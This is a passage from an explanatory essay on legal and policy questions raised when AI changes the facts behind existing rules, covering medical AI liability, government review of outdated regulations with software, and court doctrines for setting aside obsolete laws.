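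Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused symptoms. Only longer follow-up can show how many were in each group.

The MASAI trial is good evidence for dropping the second radiologist for most scans. It is much weaker evidence for dropping the first as well, because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also tested only one program in one country.

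Under the Hand formula, a programme that keeps two readers for every scan already looks hard to defend. The burden of switching to AI may even be negative, if the radiologists' time it saves is worth more than the software costs. But a woman whose cancer two radiologists missed would struggle to win a lawsuit today, because she would have to persuade the court that a method the profession has trusted for decades was careless.

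A change in official guidelines would help her, because courts treat guidelines as evidence of what careful doctors do. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI support before such a change, and that other parts of Europe have begun to follow. Guideline writers had more reason to wait. The European Commission's advice before the final MASAI results favoured two human readers, and in 2025 Britain announced its own trial, with nearly 700,000 women. Gommers and colleagues say only that AI support "may be considered for implementation".

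### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The software company AZmed reports that 50% of participants held the radiologist liable when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

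Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they were told how often the AI made mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had found a bleed that the radiologist missed, the share who blamed the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8% after participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. When the AI had missed the bleed too, telling participants how often its "all clear" was wrong reduced the share from half to a third.

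In an earlier experiment, participants judged a doctor who had to choose a dose of chemotherapy. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that they judged the doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice, even when the advice was wrong and the patient came to harm. One of the researchers, Alexander Stremitzer, warned that real verdicts also depend on expert witnesses and on how jurors influence each other.

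Together, the experiments suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid liability should usually follow the AI's recommendation. That could be bad for patients. A doctor who dismisses a false alarm spares a patient a needless biopsy, but nobody sues over that, so juries see only the cases in which overruling the AI went badly. They may not learn how often the AI is wrong unless a lawyer tells them.

How a radiologist works with the AI also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, found that jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading it twice takes longer but should reduce legal liability when the radiologist misses something. Clinics that require two readings would lose some of the time savings seen with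 AI in Sweden.

### Could negligence law push doctors out of diagnosis?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at a kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them. A hospital that already has to pay for the machine will then question why it should also pay a doctor, who costs more and creates a legal risk by disagreeing with the machine. In the long run, they write, demand for a specialty such as radiology "could shrink to near zero", and students who care about their salary will choose something else.

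The machines learned from diagnoses that doctors had made and checked. If doctors stop diagnosing, there may be few new human diagnoses to learn from and few people able to notice when the machines go wrong, perhaps because a disease or a scanner has changed. Diagnosis could then get worse for everyone, even though each hospital acted reasonably and patients might not have objected to machines that were better than doctors at first.

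One proposed remedy is to change the standard of care so that doctors must keep a meaningful role in diagnosis, even where a machine alone would perform better today.

The first step of the argument is plausible, but it would take longer than it sounds because courts still defer to medical custom. The second step has little support so far. In MASAI, radiologists did 44% less reading, but a radiologist still read every scan. Breast radiologists are also scarce in Sweden, so clinics have plenty of other work for them. The third step is the most worrying, because there is already some evidence that doctors lose skill when they rely on AI.

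*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still did without it. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop came within months.

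Even a doctor who has lost no skill can be a poor check on an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were about 80% and 20%. If a law only required a human to look at the AI's answer, that person would therefore catch fewer mistakes than a legislature might expect.

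This complicates the remedy that Froomkin and colleagues propose, which depends on what counts as meaningful human participation. A radiologist who signs off 200 AI reports an hour is in the loop but contributes very little. A hospital could instead have radiologists read a random 5% of scans before seeing the AI's result. In a programme the size of MASAI's AI group, that would take about 2,650 extra readings, a small part of the 48,000 that AI saved. These readings would give radiologists practice and the hospital an independent check on the software. Nobody yet knows how much practice radiologists need to keep their skill.

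### What standard should an AI meet?

When an AI makes the decision itself, a court needs a standard to judge it by, and lawmakers have mostly based that standard on how people act. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses careful and competent drivers, and the Cicero Institute's model bill for medical AI uses "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", as Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports. The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?* (2018) describes a related suggestion by the law professor Jane Bambauer that regulators should consider treating medical AI much as they treat human professionals.

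A human standard is hard to apply to an AI because an AI can be better on average and still make mistakes that no competent person would make. Suppose that out of 1,000 cancers, a good radiologist misses 150 and a company's program misses 100, including ten that any radiologist would have seen. Suppose also that each miss for which the company is liable costs it $100,000. If a court judges the program by its overall record, the company owes nothing. If the court compares each decision with what a competent radiologist would have done, the company owes $1 million for those ten misses. If the company is liable for every miss, it owes $10 million.

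Judging only the overall record gives the company no legal reason to fix the ten obvious failures. Making it pay for all 100 gives it a reason to fix everything it can fix cheaply. But the company would then also pay for many misses that a radiologist would not, which could keep the safer product off the market. Ryan Abbott argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that courts should judge machines by the more lenient rules of negligence if they are safer than the people they replace. He added that once such machines are common, courts should hold people to the machine's standard.

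The Hand formula probably makes more sense applied to the developer. The question is then whether the developer could have found the ten obvious failures by testing the program on more varied scans, and whether that testing would have cost less than the harm. The answer doesn't depend on whether a human would have done better, and the standard gets stricter as testing gets cheaper.

### Who pays

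Injured patients are currently most likely to sue the doctor, and developers can try to keep it that way through contracts. In an Alabama case about a death after screening for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

The AMA published a brief on this problem on 29 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the brief's principle is that each party's responsibility should follow its authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for the system's design, hospitals for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets contract terms that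 shift a vendor's losses to its customers.

The American railway law of 1893 followed similar reasoning. With medical AI, a doctor should notice if the system recommends ten times the normal dose, but may have no way of knowing that a plausible recommendation is based on an outdated diagnosis. The hospital could have prevented that second error by keeping the records current.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance, and hospitals to be responsible for harm from products that they require doctors to use. Holding hospitals responsible for those products is reasonable, since a doctor who can't refuse a tool has little control over its errors. The broader protection is harder to justify.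 A doctor could use a product as intended and still overlook an obvious mistake, and without liability would have less reason to look carefully next time. The AMA represents doctors, so its proposals would, unsurprisingly, mostly move costs to others.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because the systems are too opaque for hospitals to find the flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If regulators adopted both positions, there might be very little monitoring.

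Dividing responsibility by control also depends on knowing who did what. Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, points out that many clinical AI tools read patients' records through a shared account, so the hospital cannot tell which clinician used the tool or which data the tool read. Without better logs, a court may not be able to tell a software error from a clinician's carelessness. Even with better logs, the patient may have trouble proving that a defect caused a wrong answer. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* raises the further problem that, if doctors do better with AI than without it, the patient might have been injured even if nobody had used the AI.

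The European Union has dealt with part of this problem by making it easier to sue the manufacturer. A new directive on defective products, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require the victim to prove negligence. A court can presume a likely defect if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. This helps patients more than the AMA's scheme does, because they do not first have to work out which of three parties had control. But a patient has no claim under the directive if the product worked properly and the doctor misused it.

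### Why the duty of care needs no repeal

In the invented clinic, the duty changed without new legislation once the software became good and cheap enough. If a statute had required two radiologists for every X-ray, the clinic would have gone on paying $30 a scan for $8 worth of safety until the legislature amended it. American mammography rules do impose a fixed duty, requiring a qualified doctor to interpret each mammogram. If a program could one day read some mammograms more safely on its own, a clinic that allowed it would still be breaking the rules.

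An outdated statute can also distort the duty of care. In New York and many other states, breaking a safety statute without a good excuse counts as negligence in itself. A driver who crashes while using a hands-free system could therefore face a claim based on section 1226, even if careful drivers no longer keep a hand on the wheel when using one. The victim would still have to show that having no hand on the wheel caused the crash.

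Fixed duties also have advantages. A clinic knows in advance whether it has the required two radiologists, and an inspector can check before anyone gets hurt. Negligence law works only after an injury and a lawsuit. The tug owners learned four years after losing the barges that they should have had radios, and parties who settle out of court may leave no ruling for others to learn from. A clinic deciding today whether to buy AI has to guess what a jury will think several years from now, when the software will have changed again.

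## How governments find outdated rules

Governments don't generally keep lists of the factual premises behind their laws. To find premises that no longer hold, officials can ask the public, review rules on a schedule, search the text with software, or look for rules that people repeatedly ignore or seek exemptions from.

### Asking the public

In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gave the public a month to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to the idea of a failed premise. It explains that most federal rules predate modern AI and often assume that people operate the systems they cover. It lists five such assumptions:

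1. A person makes each decision, and others can trace the reasons back to that person.
2. Legal responsibility rests with a person or an identifiable part of an organisation.
3. A human supervises the work and can intervene.
4. Data practices do not involve the scale and reuse typical of AI.
5. Regulators are testing a fixed product or a human service, and not a system that keeps learning.

OSTP also sorted the barriers to AI into five kinds. A "regulatory mismatch" is a rule with a human-centred assumption that an agency could still apply flexibly, for example by granting a waiver. "Structural incompatibility" means the law doesn't allow that flexibility, perhaps because a statute requires a human decision-maker, so Congress may have to change it. The other three are unclear rules, rules aimed directly at AI, and organisational problems such as untrained staff. These three may also slow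 AI down, but they don't involve an outdated premise. For example, an agency that forbids its staff to use AI at work, OSTP's example of a rule aimed at AI, already knew about AI when it made the rule.

Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, gave OSTP the kind of answer it wanted. They named the rules that pilots must carry a certificate and pass a medical examination, the requirement for foot-operated brakes, and a medical device approval process that assumes a fixed design. They also objected to conflicting state laws on AI. Some of the companies that fund their organisation have an interest in these questions.

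Identifying a rule that seems outdated is easier than showing that its rationale has disappeared. An automated pilot cannot take a medical exam, but passengers still need evidence that it can fly. Fruits and colleagues also name the vehicle standard on theft protection, but thieves can still steal a driverless car. They cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why. Applicants need the reasons to spot mistakes, whether a person or a program rejected them. However, Fruits and colleagues want to replace rules about human procedures with rules about performance, which would keep much of this protection.

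Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, commended OSTP for asking. Other respondents asked for more protection. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) reports that the American Council on Education wanted human oversight and strong privacy rules, and that a group of civil rights organisations wanted safeguards against discrimination in housing and lending.

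The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked OSTP to withdraw the request. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, EPIC objects that OSTP asked only which laws hinder AI, not which new laws people need. EPIC accepts that lawmakers wrote many existing rules without considering AI, but sees this as a reason for stronger protection.

EPIC is right that the request was one-sided. AI can also make a rule too weak, as when it made tailored job applications a poor guide to ability, and companies have little reason to report that. In its six questions, OSTP never asked for evidence that a risk has fallen. But if OSTP had withdrawn the request, it would have lost useful answers about things like brake pedals. It could instead have asked where AI has changed the facts behind a rule, whether the rule is now too strict or too weak.

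OSTP said it would not respond to individual submissions, and it does not appear to have published a list of rules changed because of them. NHTSA has since proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls, but it had announced plans to revise several standards for automated vehicles earlier that September, before OSTP asked for submissions.

### Reviews on a timetable

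In a retrospective review, a government checks whether an existing rule still achieves its purpose. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which Congress passed in 1980, requires federal agencies to review certain rules within ten years of issuing them. The agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made about it, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how much technology and economic conditions have changed. The agency can then keep, amend or rescind the rule.

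Section 610 therefore already requires agencies to look for failed premises, but it covers only regulations, not statutes, and only those that significantly affect many small businesses or other small organisations. Its ten-year review period is also long given how quickly AI changes. An agency that issued a rule in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, could wait until 2032 to review it.

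The reviews often change nothing. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews from 2001 to 2006. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to action more often. Agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, which could explain the difference. But an agency reviewing its own rule also has little reason to look for problems, and keeping the rule is less work than rewriting it.

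Virginia requires agencies to review their rules every four years. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) says agencies used to skip these reviews or approve the rules without real analysis. The office was part of Governor Glenn Youngkin's administration, which had an interest in making earlier practice look bad, and the report gives no figures for how often this happened.

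Youngkin created the office in 2022 and told agencies to cut 25% of their regulatory requirements. By January 2026 the office counted a cut of 35.7%, or about 120,000 of 335,511 requirements. Much of that reduction did not come from deleting requirements. When the cosmetology board reduced compulsory training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it received credit for cutting a third of a requirement. The housing department judged 98.5% of its building and fire requirements critical to health, safety and welfare, so it estimated that its changes to the building code had saved $24,102 on a new house and counted this as a 25.7% cut. The department accounts for about 40% of the statewide reduction.

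Some of these changes may well be good, but a target gives agencies a reason to cut rules whether or not any facts have changed. The total does not show how many of those rules had lost their original rationale.

### Searching the text with software

San Francisco's municipal codes and resolutions contain about 16 million words, and until recently officials could search them only by keyword. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with governments, helped the city find every report that its laws require officials to write.

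RegLab's software, called STARA, splits the legal code into short passages and attaches the headings and definitions needed to understand each one. A user describes what to look for, and a broad keyword filter produces a shortlist. A language model then checks each shortlisted passage against the description and generates an explanation of the result.

STARA found 528 required reports. According to Apolitical, city lawyers checked every result by hand, and the city could change 488 of the requirements by ordinary legislation. After consulting departments, the city attorney proposed deleting or merging about 175 of those 488 (36%), including a requirement to report on newspaper racks every two years.

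The Board of Supervisors passed the resulting 362-page ordinance by seven votes to four in July 2026, Mission Local (2026) reported. The board had delayed the vote because several supervisors couldn't follow all the changes, and one used Anthropic's Claude to understand them. Amendments restored some reports, including data on domestic violence. The ordinance also reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from yearly to once every five years. Unlike newspaper racks, which have largely disappeared, surveillance cameras are still in use, so the decision to audit them less often depended on how much supervision the city wanted. Software can list the newspaper rack report and the surveillance audit together without showing this difference.

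*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) tested STARA's searches for provisions on federal crimes, reports to Congress and San Francisco's commissions. Between 94% and 98% of the provisions it returned were relevant, and it found at least 99.5% of those on lists that people had already compiled. But the team checked only 50 results for each task, so where it measured 94%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. STARA may also miss the same oddly worded provisions as the people who compiled the lists, since both used keywords.

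Other software has done much worse. RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that a survey tool from the legal publisher Westlaw invented 121 provisions, more than half of those it returned. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) tested five general models on questions about state unemployment insurance, checking the results against answers that government lawyers had compiled. The best model was right 68% of the time. One model misread a federal threshold of 20 days, each in a different week, as 20 weeks. Those models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Governments are already using AI on their laws despite such errors. Hariri and Ho note that Ohio claims to have used an AI tool to eliminate five million words, a third of its state code.

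In 2025, Virginia began using AI to look for unnecessary rules. The software suggested that most guidance documents could be 10% to 50% shorter. The state halved the length of its guidance, but almost entirely by deleting whole documents. It also cut requirements by 35.7%, but its report does not show how much the AI contributed. The report gives no error rate for the AI, though it warns of false positives when a regulation doesn't cite all the statutes behind it.

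In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to use AI to scan about 200,000 federal regulations and delete half of them, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The software had processed 1,083 sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and a HUD employee said it had made several errors. In May 2026 FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported that it was unclear whether HUD had rescinded any rule because of the software.

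### Why a false premise is harder to find

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises others on procedure, has recommended good practice for agencies that buy or use software to review their existing rules. ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023) suggests that such software could find typing errors, wrong cross-references, and rules that overlap or are redundant or outmoded. The errors, overlaps and redundancies are visible in the text, but only some outmoded rules can be identified that way, such as one that mentions newspaper racks or an agency that no longer exists.

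Section 1226, New York's one-hand rule, has no such clue, because hands, steering mechanisms and motor vehicles all still exist. A search for rules that mention a driver would find it, but also thousands that are still sound. To tell them apart, someone has to know that some cars can now steer themselves, how safely they do it, and who is inside. That evidence is in crash records, not in the legal code. Similarly, the wording of the 60-minute rule for twin-engined airliners did not change when jet engines became reliable.

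Software might have flagged section 1226 another way, by comparing New York's laws with those of other states, as Virginia's tools do with its regulations. The comparison would have shown that only New York had a one-hand rule. That would have been a good reason to look more closely, though it would not have shown whether New York or the other states were right.

A language model could also draft the premise each rule seems to rest on and suggest evidence that would test it. This would help with the first step of the test for a lost rationale. But the model might give a popular explanation that is probably wrong, such as the medical explanation for the year-and-a-day rule, so someone who knows the history would have to check its drafts.

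HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of instructions and slides for staff on DOGE's software, lists nine criteria for eliminating a regulation, including weak statutory authority, constitutional doubts, high costs, harm to innovation and repetition of the statute. Staff could add outdated requirements themselves, but none of the nine criteria covers changed circumstances. The software could therefore flag a regulation whose premise is still sound, or miss one whose premise failed long ago because it has a firm basis in statute and meets few of the other criteria.

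### Signals from practice

A request for an exemption often identifies a rule's failed premise more precisely than a search of the text does. The company applying has to name the rule, explain why it doesn't fit, and usually offer evidence of safety. It also spends money on the application, which suggests that the rule is a real obstacle. General Motors applied in January 2018 for exemptions for a self-driving car, and Fruits and colleagues recount that NHTSA took 15 months just to ask for public comments. GM withdrew the application in 2020, before NHTSA had decided on it. NHTSA could have treated the application as early notice that its standards were written for cars with drivers, years before Zoox received its exemption.

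Agencies could count waiver requests and review a rule after, say, the third request that raises the same problem. However, companies will also seek waivers from sound rules if compliance is expensive enough, and people without lawyers may never ask. A prospective volunteer adviser like Upsolve's pastor, for example, cannot simply apply to a regulator for a waiver.

Rules that nobody follows may also be outdated. Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports to Congress that agencies had to make public, but found only 42 on the official website for such reports. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026), RegLab researchers report that agencies may never have completed 30% of California's ongoing reports. One report took 3,500 staff hours and cost more than $870,000, so it matters whether anyone reads it. Virginia removed more than 57,000 requirements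 from technical documents that its regulations had incorporated, many of which agencies had stopped enforcing.

Disobedience is weaker evidence that a rule is outdated when people have a reason to break it. Parents in California put their children in Waymo cars because it was convenient, and many drivers break speed limits, but neither fact shows that the danger has gone.

Insurance prices are useful evidence about risk because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates one. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile while the car's driver-assistance system was engaged. If other insurers did the same and kept the discount for years, that would be good evidence that the system reduces crashes. But one company's new discount could also be a way to win customers. Premiums also reflect only the losses an insurer expects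 to pay, so they can leave out harm that never leads to a claim, and they may be too low if a rare software fault has not happened yet.

Complaints are easy to collect, and section 610 already requires agencies to consider them. But people complain about harm they can see, and a patient who never got an appointment probably won't blame the licensing law. A rule may therefore draw few complaints just because the people it hurts don't know it exists.

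### Who has to prove it

An official who suspects a premise has failed still has to decide what to do if the evidence is unclear. HUD's instructions made deletion "the default case". Staff had to write three or four sentences to explain why they wanted to keep a regulation that the software had classed as unnecessary, but only about one sentence to explain why they wanted to delete one it had classed as necessary.

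An agency that deletes flagged rules by default removes more outdated rules but also loses more sound ones. Suppose a hypothetical agency has 10,000 rules, 200 of which rest on premises that have failed. Software flags 90% of the outdated rules (180) and 5% of the sound ones (490), so nearly three-quarters of the flagged rules are sound. If the agency deletes every flagged rule unless a reviewer objects, and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, it loses 98 sound rules along with the 180 outdated ones. If reviewers must instead prove that a premise has failed, and can do so for half of the 180 outdated rules, the agency removes 90 of them and keeps almost every sound rule. Deleting by default makes sense for rules requiring reports that nobody reads. It is much more dangerous for fire safety rules, where one mistaken deletion could do more harm than all the outdated rules together.

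Whoever bears the burden of proof should be able to get the evidence. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and Doctronic has records of its chatbot's conversations, so it is reasonable to make such companies prove their case. They should also have to disclose unfavourable results and let outsiders check the data. The regulator should state what harm the rule prevents, so that the company has a definite claim to answer.

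Sometimes the rule's defenders are better placed to produce evidence. In the dispute over house sale closings, Virginia's legislature put the burden of proof on the state bar, which could at least look for mistakes because other providers were already handling closings. A complete ban can leave both sides without evidence, as British ministers found with light cars in 1896. When that happens, nobody can meet a burden of proof until the government allows a limited trial or finds a place that never had the ban.

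## What courts can do about an outdated rule

Someone who can't wait for a legislature or agency to revise an outdated rule can ask a judge to set it aside. The chance of success depends largely on who made the rule. Judges can drop rules that earlier judges made, but they have much less freedom with a statute, even if its factual premise plainly no longer holds.

### When the reason for a rule ends

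Lawyers have an old maxim for this problem, *cessante ratione legis cessat ipsa lex* ("when the reason for a law ceases, so does the law itself"). The US Supreme Court quoted it with approval in *Funk v. United States* (1933). Funk was on trial for conspiring to break the Prohibition laws and wanted his wife to testify for him, but the trial court twice refused to hear her. The common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, barred a wife from giving evidence for her husband. The usual explanation was that anyone with an interest in the result might lie, and that jurors could not be trusted to notice.

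In Funk v. United States, Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, thought that cross-examination and more intelligent jurors had almost removed the danger that a wife would lie for her husband in court. The law already let defendants testify for themselves, though they had more to gain from lying than their wives did. The Court overruled two of its own decisions and reversed Funk's conviction. Sutherland added that the danger "never was as great as claimed", so the rule barring wives' testimony may always have been partly a mistake.

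Judges can revise the common law in this way because it rests on their own reasoning. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, calls courts a "default forum" because they have to decide the cases in front of them even if Parliament does nothing. In 1815, for example, an English court held that a board overhanging a neighbour's garden was not a trespass, since otherwise a balloonist would trespass on every field he crossed. The ruling began to limit landowners' rights to the airspace above their land long before there were aeroplanes. Bennett Moses notes, however, that this kind of reform is slow and piecemeal.

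Sutherland claimed this power only where Congress had not legislated. Tennessee's judges could therefore abolish the year-and-a-day rule, which was common law, but California's presumption about fatherhood was a statute, so changing it was up to the legislature. A statute gets its force from the legislature's vote, and legislators may have passed it, or left it alone since, for reasons that still hold. Most of the rules that AI unsettles are statutes or regulations, so the maxim has little direct use against them. The main exception is the duty of care, which judges already adjust as technology improves.

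### Reading a statute by its purpose

A judge can sometimes get a similar result by interpretation. American securities law makes company insiders hand over any profit from buying and selling their company's shares within six months, to discourage them from trading on inside information. In *Petteys v. Butler* (1966), a federal appeals court cited the maxim and held that one transaction was not a "purchase" under that law, because counting it as one would not serve the law's purpose. *Common Sense About the Age of Statutes* (MacIsaac, 1983), a book review that mentions the case, argues that inventive judges can keep most vaguely worded statutes current. Judges can also stretch an old law to cover a new harm. For example, an 1899 American statute on rivers and harbours proved useful against modern water pollution.

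Interpretation works less well when the wording is clear. A judge could fairly hold that a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi does not "operate" it, so New York's one-hand rule does not apply to the passenger. But the judge might then have to decide who does operate it, and if the company does, it breaks the rule on every trip. A person in the driver's seat with a hands-free system engaged is in a worse position, because the rule's wording allows no exception. Many American judges also now give more weight to the ordinary meaning of a statute's words than to its purpose, which makes a decision like *Petteys* harder to repeat.

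### Laws that nobody enforces

Desuetude is the doctrine that a statute can lapse through long disuse. It comes from Roman law, and West Virginia's highest court applied it in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992). A lawyer whose father owned an oil company told its manager, who had embezzled nearly $400,000, to repay the money or face prosecution. A 1923 statute made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting an offence, and the state bar's ethics committee wanted the lawyer publicly reprimanded.

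Justice Neely dismissed the charges. His opinion sets three conditions for treating a criminal statute as dead:

1. The statute forbids only conduct that is wrong because the law says so, and not conduct that is wrong in itself.
2. People have broken it openly and widely for a long time.
3. The authorities have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The first condition excludes serious crimes from the doctrine. Neely remarked that the state could still prosecute an axe murderer even if nobody had used the relevant statute since Lizzie Borden's acquittal. In *Printz*, the last reported prosecution under the 1923 statute was in 1938, and lawyers considered it normal to negotiate for repayment. The court voided the statute only for victims seeking their own money back, and said the legislature could revive it by passing it again.

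Neely based the doctrine on fairness to the one person whom the state picks out for punishment, so it does not directly depend on whether the law's rationale still holds. Police may enforce a law every day after it has lost its rationale. Officials may also ignore a law for a long time while its rationale is still good, as they did with laws of 1872 and 1873 against racial discrimination in Washington's restaurants. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court held that failure to enforce a law does not repeal it, so those laws were available again when they were badly needed.

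Steven Askin, a West Virginian who had lost his law licence, raised desuetude as a defence to charges of practising law without one. He argued that he could find no published appeal decision about a prosecution under the statute. In *State of West Virginia v. Steven M. Askin* (2011), the state's highest court ruled that this was not enough because he had shown neither widespread violation nor a policy of non-enforcement. It upheld his conviction on 11 counts, with a fine of $100 for each.

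An AI company might do somewhat better on the second condition, because chatbots now give legal advice openly and on a huge scale. But they have done so for only a few years, and states still enforce the ban against people. A judge could also decide that the ban had lapsed only for software, much as the *Printz* court voided only part of the 1923 statute. That would require a consistent policy of not enforcing the ban against chatbots.

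If a state rarely enforces a law, courts may refuse to hear a challenge to it. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 but had brought only one known prosecution, a test case, by the time married couples and a doctor challenged the law in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961). The Supreme Court declined to rule on the law because the state was not really enforcing it. The Court struck the law down four years later, after Connecticut prosecuted two people who ran a birth control clinic. A New York driver who has never been ticketed for driving with no hands on the wheel may likewise have trouble getting a court to consider section 1226.

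### When the facts behind a statute change

The Constitution provides the best basis for arguing that a law's premise has failed. In 1919 Congress imposed rent control on Washington, which had filled with government workers during the First World War. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1921. Congress then extended it twice, declaring in May 1922 that the housing emergency still existed. That August, a commission reduced the rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and the owners sued.

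Justice Holmes wrote in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) that a law which depends on an emergency or some other set of facts "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". By the time the Court ruled on the rent law in that case, the government needed fewer employees and builders were putting up new homes. Holmes said that if the only question were whether the law was still in force, the Court would have to say it was not. But the case was about rents in 1922, so the Court sent it back to a lower court to find out what conditions were like then.

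*Chastleton* was an unusually easy case because Congress had stated the law's premise and set an expiry date, and few statutes have either.

A harder case began with the Filled Milk Act of 1923, which banned shipping filled milk (skimmed milk with any fat other than milk fat added) across state lines. Congress had concluded that filled milk was bad for people's health and that sellers could easily pass it off as real milk. The government prosecuted Carolene Products for shipping Milnut, a mixture of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), Justice Stone upheld the Act, but he accepted that a party may challenge a statute by showing that the facts behind it "have ceased to exist".

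Stone then made such a challenge very difficult. Under what lawyers call the rational basis test, a court may ask only whether the statute has support in "any state of facts either known or which could reasonably be assumed". If the question is debatable, the legislature's answer stands. Stone also described a narrower challenge, which may suit AI better. A company can argue that its product falls within a banned class but is so different from the rest that the reason for the ban does not apply to it. Even then, a court may consider how hard it would be for officials to separate the product from the others. Officials can easily separate a car without a steering wheel from ordinary cars, but they would find it much harder to tell a safe medical chatbot from a dangerous one.

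Carolene Products lost again in 1944 and afterwards sold its milk only in the states where it was made. It later renamed itself Milnot, after its product, and sued the government. In *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972), District Judge Morgan ruled that the ban could no longer apply to the product, which by then contained soya oil and added vitamins. Companies could legally ship new imitation milks between states, including some also made from skimmed milk and vegetable oil. At least six looked almost identical to milk. Morgan found that the old danger of confusion had "long since ceased to exist", and that it was irrational to ban one product while allowing the others. The earlier defeats did not bind the company because the facts had changed.

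A single trial judge issued the ruling 49 years after the Act, on facts that neither side disputed. Eleven states had already abandoned their own bans, six of them because of court rulings. Nearly identical products were also already legal, which probably mattered more than anything about Milnot itself. The ruling is therefore only weak evidence that the argument will often succeed, though it is good evidence that it can.

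State courts have occasionally gone further. MacIsaac mentions a 1978 North Dakota decision that struck down a limit on malpractice compensation. The court thought either the legislature had been misinformed about insurance rates or the situation had since changed. Other judges criticised the decision.

Courts give changed facts more weight when the constitution demands a stronger justification for a law. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval to change their voting laws, largely because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. The four dissenting justices thought Congress had gathered ample evidence that the formula was still needed. Courts apply only the rational basis test to most rules about vehicles and licences. New York's ban on lay legal advice was subject to a somewhat stricter test in Upsolve's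 case, but Judge Kaplan still dismissed the challenge without a trial.

### Calabresi's proposal

Guido Calabresi's 1982 book, *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, argues that judges should be able to treat an outdated statute as they would an old precedent, by openly revising it or by pushing the legislature to reconsider it. In his view, legislatures find it much easier to pass a law than to revise one, so statutes survive long after they have lost their support, and judges twist the constitution or the statute's words to avoid bad results.

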